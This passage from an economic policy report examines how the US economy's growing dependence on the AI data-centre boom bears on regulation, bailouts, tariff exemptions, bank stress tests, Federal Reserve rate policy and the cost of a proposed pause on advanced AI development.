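Dependence is also a reason to regulate AI sooner. If the economy has more to lose each year, a government that expects to regulate AI eventually should do so while the cost is low. In Furman's model, a reversal at the end of 2028 would cost more than twice as much as one now. Waiting also makes regulation harder politically, because more voters will hold AI shares in their pensions.

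In Furman's model, a bust mostly reverses the boom's gains. A country that limited the boom early would give up the extra output in the good years and still end up in about the same place. Early limits help only if a bust does additional harm, for example by bankrupting lenders or leaving people out of work for years.

That additional harm would come mainly through share prices and debt, which also caused most of the damage in the severe case described earlier. The reply therefore supports limiting borrowing more than it supports limiting construction. Both arguments also weaken if AI adds little to growth after imports. If AI adds 0.8 points a year, as Knightley estimates, a government has reason to worry about stopping the boom. If it adds about zero, as Chinn estimates for the third quarter of 2026, the threat to growth comes almost entirely from the stock market.

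### What the midterm elections did to AI shares

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress, and voters in several states passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data centre construction, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. If investors had sold because they feared the election results, the fall would be good evidence that expected regulation moves AI shares.

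The day in between, 4 November, is better evidence. The Dow rose 3%, but the power company Vistra fell 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. Nvidia fell 3%, while some of the largest technology companies gained. Companies that depend on new construction lost value while investors were buying almost everything else, which fits a fear of building bans. The largest data centre owners might benefit from such bans, since the sites they already run would become scarcer.

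Thursday's fall had causes besides the election. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11% after weak technology earnings, and South Korea's main share index had dropped 5.28% overnight. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentioned higher interest rates, doubts about returns on AI spending and news that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some data centre projects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) noted that market coverage had not shown the election to be the only cause.

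US stocks lost roughly $3 trillion that day. By Chinn's calculation, a loss of that size would cut household spending by about 0.25% of GDP if it never reversed. The election result's effect on spending through stock prices must be smaller, because fear of regulation explains only part of the fall.

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, the Straits Times reported. Yearly additions could still grow despite that loss. If they were due to rise by half by 2028, losing 30% of them would leave them about 5% above today's level. Some analysts quoted by Gioino thought political resistance could make a bubble deflate gradually rather than burst.

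### Rescuing AI companies

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to finance AI chips and data centres. OpenAI soon said it was not seeking one. David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout on 6 November, writing that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and "If one fails, others will take its place" (Stocktwits, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025).

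Less than three weeks later, some readers took his warning about a recession to mean that he had changed his mind, which he denied the next day. Still, lenders have reason to doubt a promise of no rescue when the official who made it also says that the country cannot afford a reversal. If they expect help, they will lend more cheaply to risky projects, which economists call moral hazard, and a rescue becomes more likely.

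A guarantee costs something even if the borrower never defaults. On 5 November 2026, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of about 12.7% of the insured amount a year, according to the Straits Times. At that price, a federal guarantee on $10 billion of the company's debt would be a subsidy worth about $1.3 billion a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply roughly a one-in-five chance of default each year, though insurers also charge extra for bearing the risk.

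Sacks's point that rivals would replace a failed AI company is sound for models, because a business that uses one developer's chatbot can usually switch to another within weeks. The point is weaker for contracts, because no rival would have to take over the roughly $580 billion that OpenAI had promised Microsoft and Oracle. In a bankruptcy, shareholders and lenders would take the loss, but new tenants could rent the data centres at lower prices, and most of the useful equipment would keep running.

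The case for a rescue is strongest when a failure would cut off credit to unrelated borrowers, as bank failures did in 2008. A government could then lend to sound banks against good collateral and let the AI company fail. If it helped a company directly, it could ask for shares in return, so that taxpayers would gain from a recovery. The Treasury did this with General Motors and still lost about $11 billion.

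Helping households avoids most of these problems. The usual response to a recession combines lower interest rates, higher unemployment benefits and aid to state governments. These measures work whatever caused the slump, and they give no company a reason to take bigger risks. But they are slower to protect a town that has lost its main building project.

### Tariff exemptions

The government already supports the AI boom through trade policy. In mid-2025 Trump exempted servers and other AI equipment from his global tariffs, and these imports now enter almost duty-free, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade. Cato suggests that other American industries might also do better with the same treatment.

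A 15% tariff would add $45,000 to the price of a $300,000 server. In mid-2026 the US was importing about $720 billion a year of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, so a 15% tariff on all of them would raise up to $108 billion a year if imports did not fall. Exempting these goods gives one group of buyers a large benefit, though the exemption also covers ordinary laptops and chips for cars.

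Removing the exemption would do less direct harm to GDP than the exemption's size suggests, because most of the servers that companies stopped buying would have been imported. But it would add to the rise in computer prices and strain the finances of neoclouds that are short of money. American factories could not replace the imports quickly, so supporters of the exemption can fairly say that taxing those imports would protect few jobs.

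The exemption also increases dependence. A factory owner who pays a tariff on an imported machine tool competes for workers and credit with a data centre owner who pays none on servers. Cato's remedy, cheaper imports for everyone, would reduce the data centre owner's advantage without slowing AI. The tariffs have defenders because this remedy would reduce Treasury revenue and expose protected producers to more competition.

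### Debt disclosure and bank tests

Better disclosure would cost far less than a rescue. The public learned the size of Anthropic's commitments when the company filed to sell shares. Private developers don't have to publish such figures. Even a careful reader of that filing could have missed Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips. A regulator could require large companies to list, in one place and by year, the leases they have signed, the debts they have guaranteed and the share of their order backlog from each major customer.

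Companies would object that disclosure could reveal their prices and suppliers to rivals. They already have to disclose significant leases that have not yet begun, so part of the information is already in the notes to their accounts. Disclosure might also trigger a sell-off by revealing weaknesses, although investors would probably react worse if they discovered them during a crisis. A rule for listed companies would miss many private credit funds and the borrowers they finance.

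Bank stress tests could find some of those hidden risks. Every year the Federal Reserve calculates how much capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, large banks would have left after a hypothetical recession. The 2025 test assumed a 50% fall in share prices, a 30% fall in commercial property prices and 10% unemployment, so it was already harsher than the severe case in most respects. It was less suited to a shock concentrated in one industry that makes data centres, used chips and loans to private credit funds lose value together.

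Suppose a bank with $120 billion of capital has lent $40 billion to data centre developers and $60 billion to private credit funds. If it lost 20% of the developer loans and 5% of the fund loans, it would lose $11 billion, or about 9% of its capital, which it could survive. A bank with the same capital that had lent three times as much to both would lose more than a quarter of it. Regulators could use tests of this kind to see which banks are closer to the second example. The tests would not cover insurers or pension funds, and banks might respond by moving risky loans to lenders that nobody tests.

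### Competition policy

Breaking up or restraining large AI companies would reduce the dependence less than one might expect. Ten independent cloud companies that all served AI developers and bought chips from Nvidia would still lose business together if demand for AI fell.

Competition policy does more good by making it believable that the government would refuse to rescue a failing AI company. Sacks's promise depends on the country having several developers that could replace one that failed, so mergers among them would weaken that promise. Regulators could also look closely at suppliers' stakes in their customers, though Chicago Booth Review reported that finance experts on the Clark Center's panel disagreed about whether such deals spread the risk or contain it.

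A downturn would make the policy harder to apply, because the obvious buyer for a failing neocloud would be a hyperscaler that already holds a large share of the market. Blocking the sale could leave data centres idle, while allowing it would increase concentration. Selling the data centres to several buyers might avoid both problems, if enough buyers had the money.

### The Federal Reserve's difficulty

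Interest rates affect the whole economy, so the Fed cannot use them to cool only AI spending. In his speech *The Economic Mixdown* on 23 November 2026, John Williams, the New York Fed's president and vice chair of the committee that sets rates, put inflation at about 3.5%, well above the Fed's 2% target. He blamed tariffs, conflicts that had disrupted energy supplies, and demand from "the surge in AI-related investments". Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, quotes the speech at length and adds an analysis in *Work to Do* (2026).

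Central banks often ignore, or "look through", a price rise that comes from a single shock, such as a bad harvest, because it will not happen again. Williams had already said in July that AI might be different, and that if it keeps demand above supply, "you don't look through this", according to Fortune (2026). A week later he described "a race between available supply and surging demand", though he still thought interest rates were well positioned, as The Edge Singapore reported.

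The Fed then raised its rate by a quarter of a point in September and held it in October, according to Morningstar's *Fed's Williams Says Still Work to Do* (2026). The rate stands between 3.75% and 4%. On 25 November, markets put the chance of another quarter-point rise in December at 99%, Sahm noted.

Higher rates slow AI investment less than they slow home building, which is already weak. Williams described a "two-track economy", in which AI investment and wealth effects support growth while housing and other investment stay weak. Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Fed, argued in a presentation at Harvard that AI's demand for capital raises financing costs and crowds out investment in other sectors, which a rate rise would make worse (Brainard, 2025).

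To slow AI spending itself, the Fed would have to make money scarce for the builders or lower the share prices that help to finance them. Lowering share prices could cause the market fall that accounts for most of the damage in the severe case. Duprey (2026), in *The Fed Just Said AI May Be a Major Threat*, concluded from Williams's speech that rate rises are a danger to the AI industry, warning that higher borrowing costs could force AI companies to cut capital spending. Williams himself did not present rate rises that way.

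Waiting to raise interest rates also has risks, because the Fed might need much larger increases later if inflation stayed high and people came to expect it. Williams expects inflation to slow to just above 2% in 2027, partly because he thinks the supply of AI-related goods will catch up with demand. That part of the forecast looks optimistic, because the main new memory factories are not due to start production until 2028.

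Sahm reads the current interest rate rises as insurance, since nearly all of the improvement Williams forecasts comes from outside the Fed. A small increase would fit that purpose and leave the Fed more room to cut in a bust, though from today's level it could cut by only about 3.75 points, a point less than in 2001. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, has put more weight on AI's potential to speed up growth, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026). Williams and Warsh could both be right, because data centres need workers and materials now and any gain in productivity comes later.

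### What a pause would cost

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would apply to systems already in use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither proposal has become law.

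Opponents of a pause say it would do great economic damage. Sacks, for example, compared a stop to halting the economy. Supporters point to the harm from continuing. A staff report that Sanders released in October 2025 estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate relied partly on ChatGPT's ratings of how many tasks in each occupation a machine could do, so it is a very rough guide to job losses, and it does not measure what a pause would save.

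The closest published estimates, including one by Bivens in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, cover a fall in AI investment or share prices, whatever its cause. None models the effect of a law.

| Source | Event | Effect on US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman | The data centre boom ends and the gains on AI shares disappear | 0.5 points lower in the first year, 0.25 in the second |
| Bivens | AI stops adding to investment and household wealth, on aggressive assumptions | About 1 point lower |
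| Pringle, citing Oxford Economics | A technology downturn | Growth falls below 1% |

Bivens called a loss of one percentage point of growth "halfway to recession" because the economy's sustainable growth rate is probably below 2%. He expected unemployment to start rising if growth slowed by that much.

A pause might cost less than these events or more, depending on what it covered. If it stopped only the training of new frontier models and cut data centre investment by a fifth, the direct loss of US output would be about $42 billion, or 0.14% of GDP, under the moderate case's assumptions. Investors' reaction could make the loss several times larger. A government could reduce the harm by announcing the pause well in advance, and the Fed could probably cut rates sooner, since one source of inflation would have weakened.

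The developers' contracts would be a serious obstacle to a pause in training. Anthropic's payments for the coming year already match its revenue at the current pace, and they grow after that. If it couldn't train new models, it could meet those payments only if sales of its existing ones kept growing quickly. About a quarter of its commitments are conditional or let it withdraw. The rest would become a problem for its cloud suppliers and their lenders, so a law that paused training would probably also need a plan for the contracts.

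The larger economic cost could come from delaying any productivity gains. If AI would otherwise have raised growth by half a percentage point a year, a two-year pause would leave GDP about 1% lower, or $310 billion a year, until the country caught up. Economy-wide figures do not yet show such a gain.

Supporters want a pause mainly to reduce the risk of a disaster, which GDP forecasts leave out. That benefit can still be roughly compared with the lost GDP. Suppose a disaster would destroy one year's output, $31 trillion. A pause that caused the severe case's loss of $930 billion would then be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than three percentage points. With the moderate case's loss of $250 billion, a reduction of less than one point would be enough.
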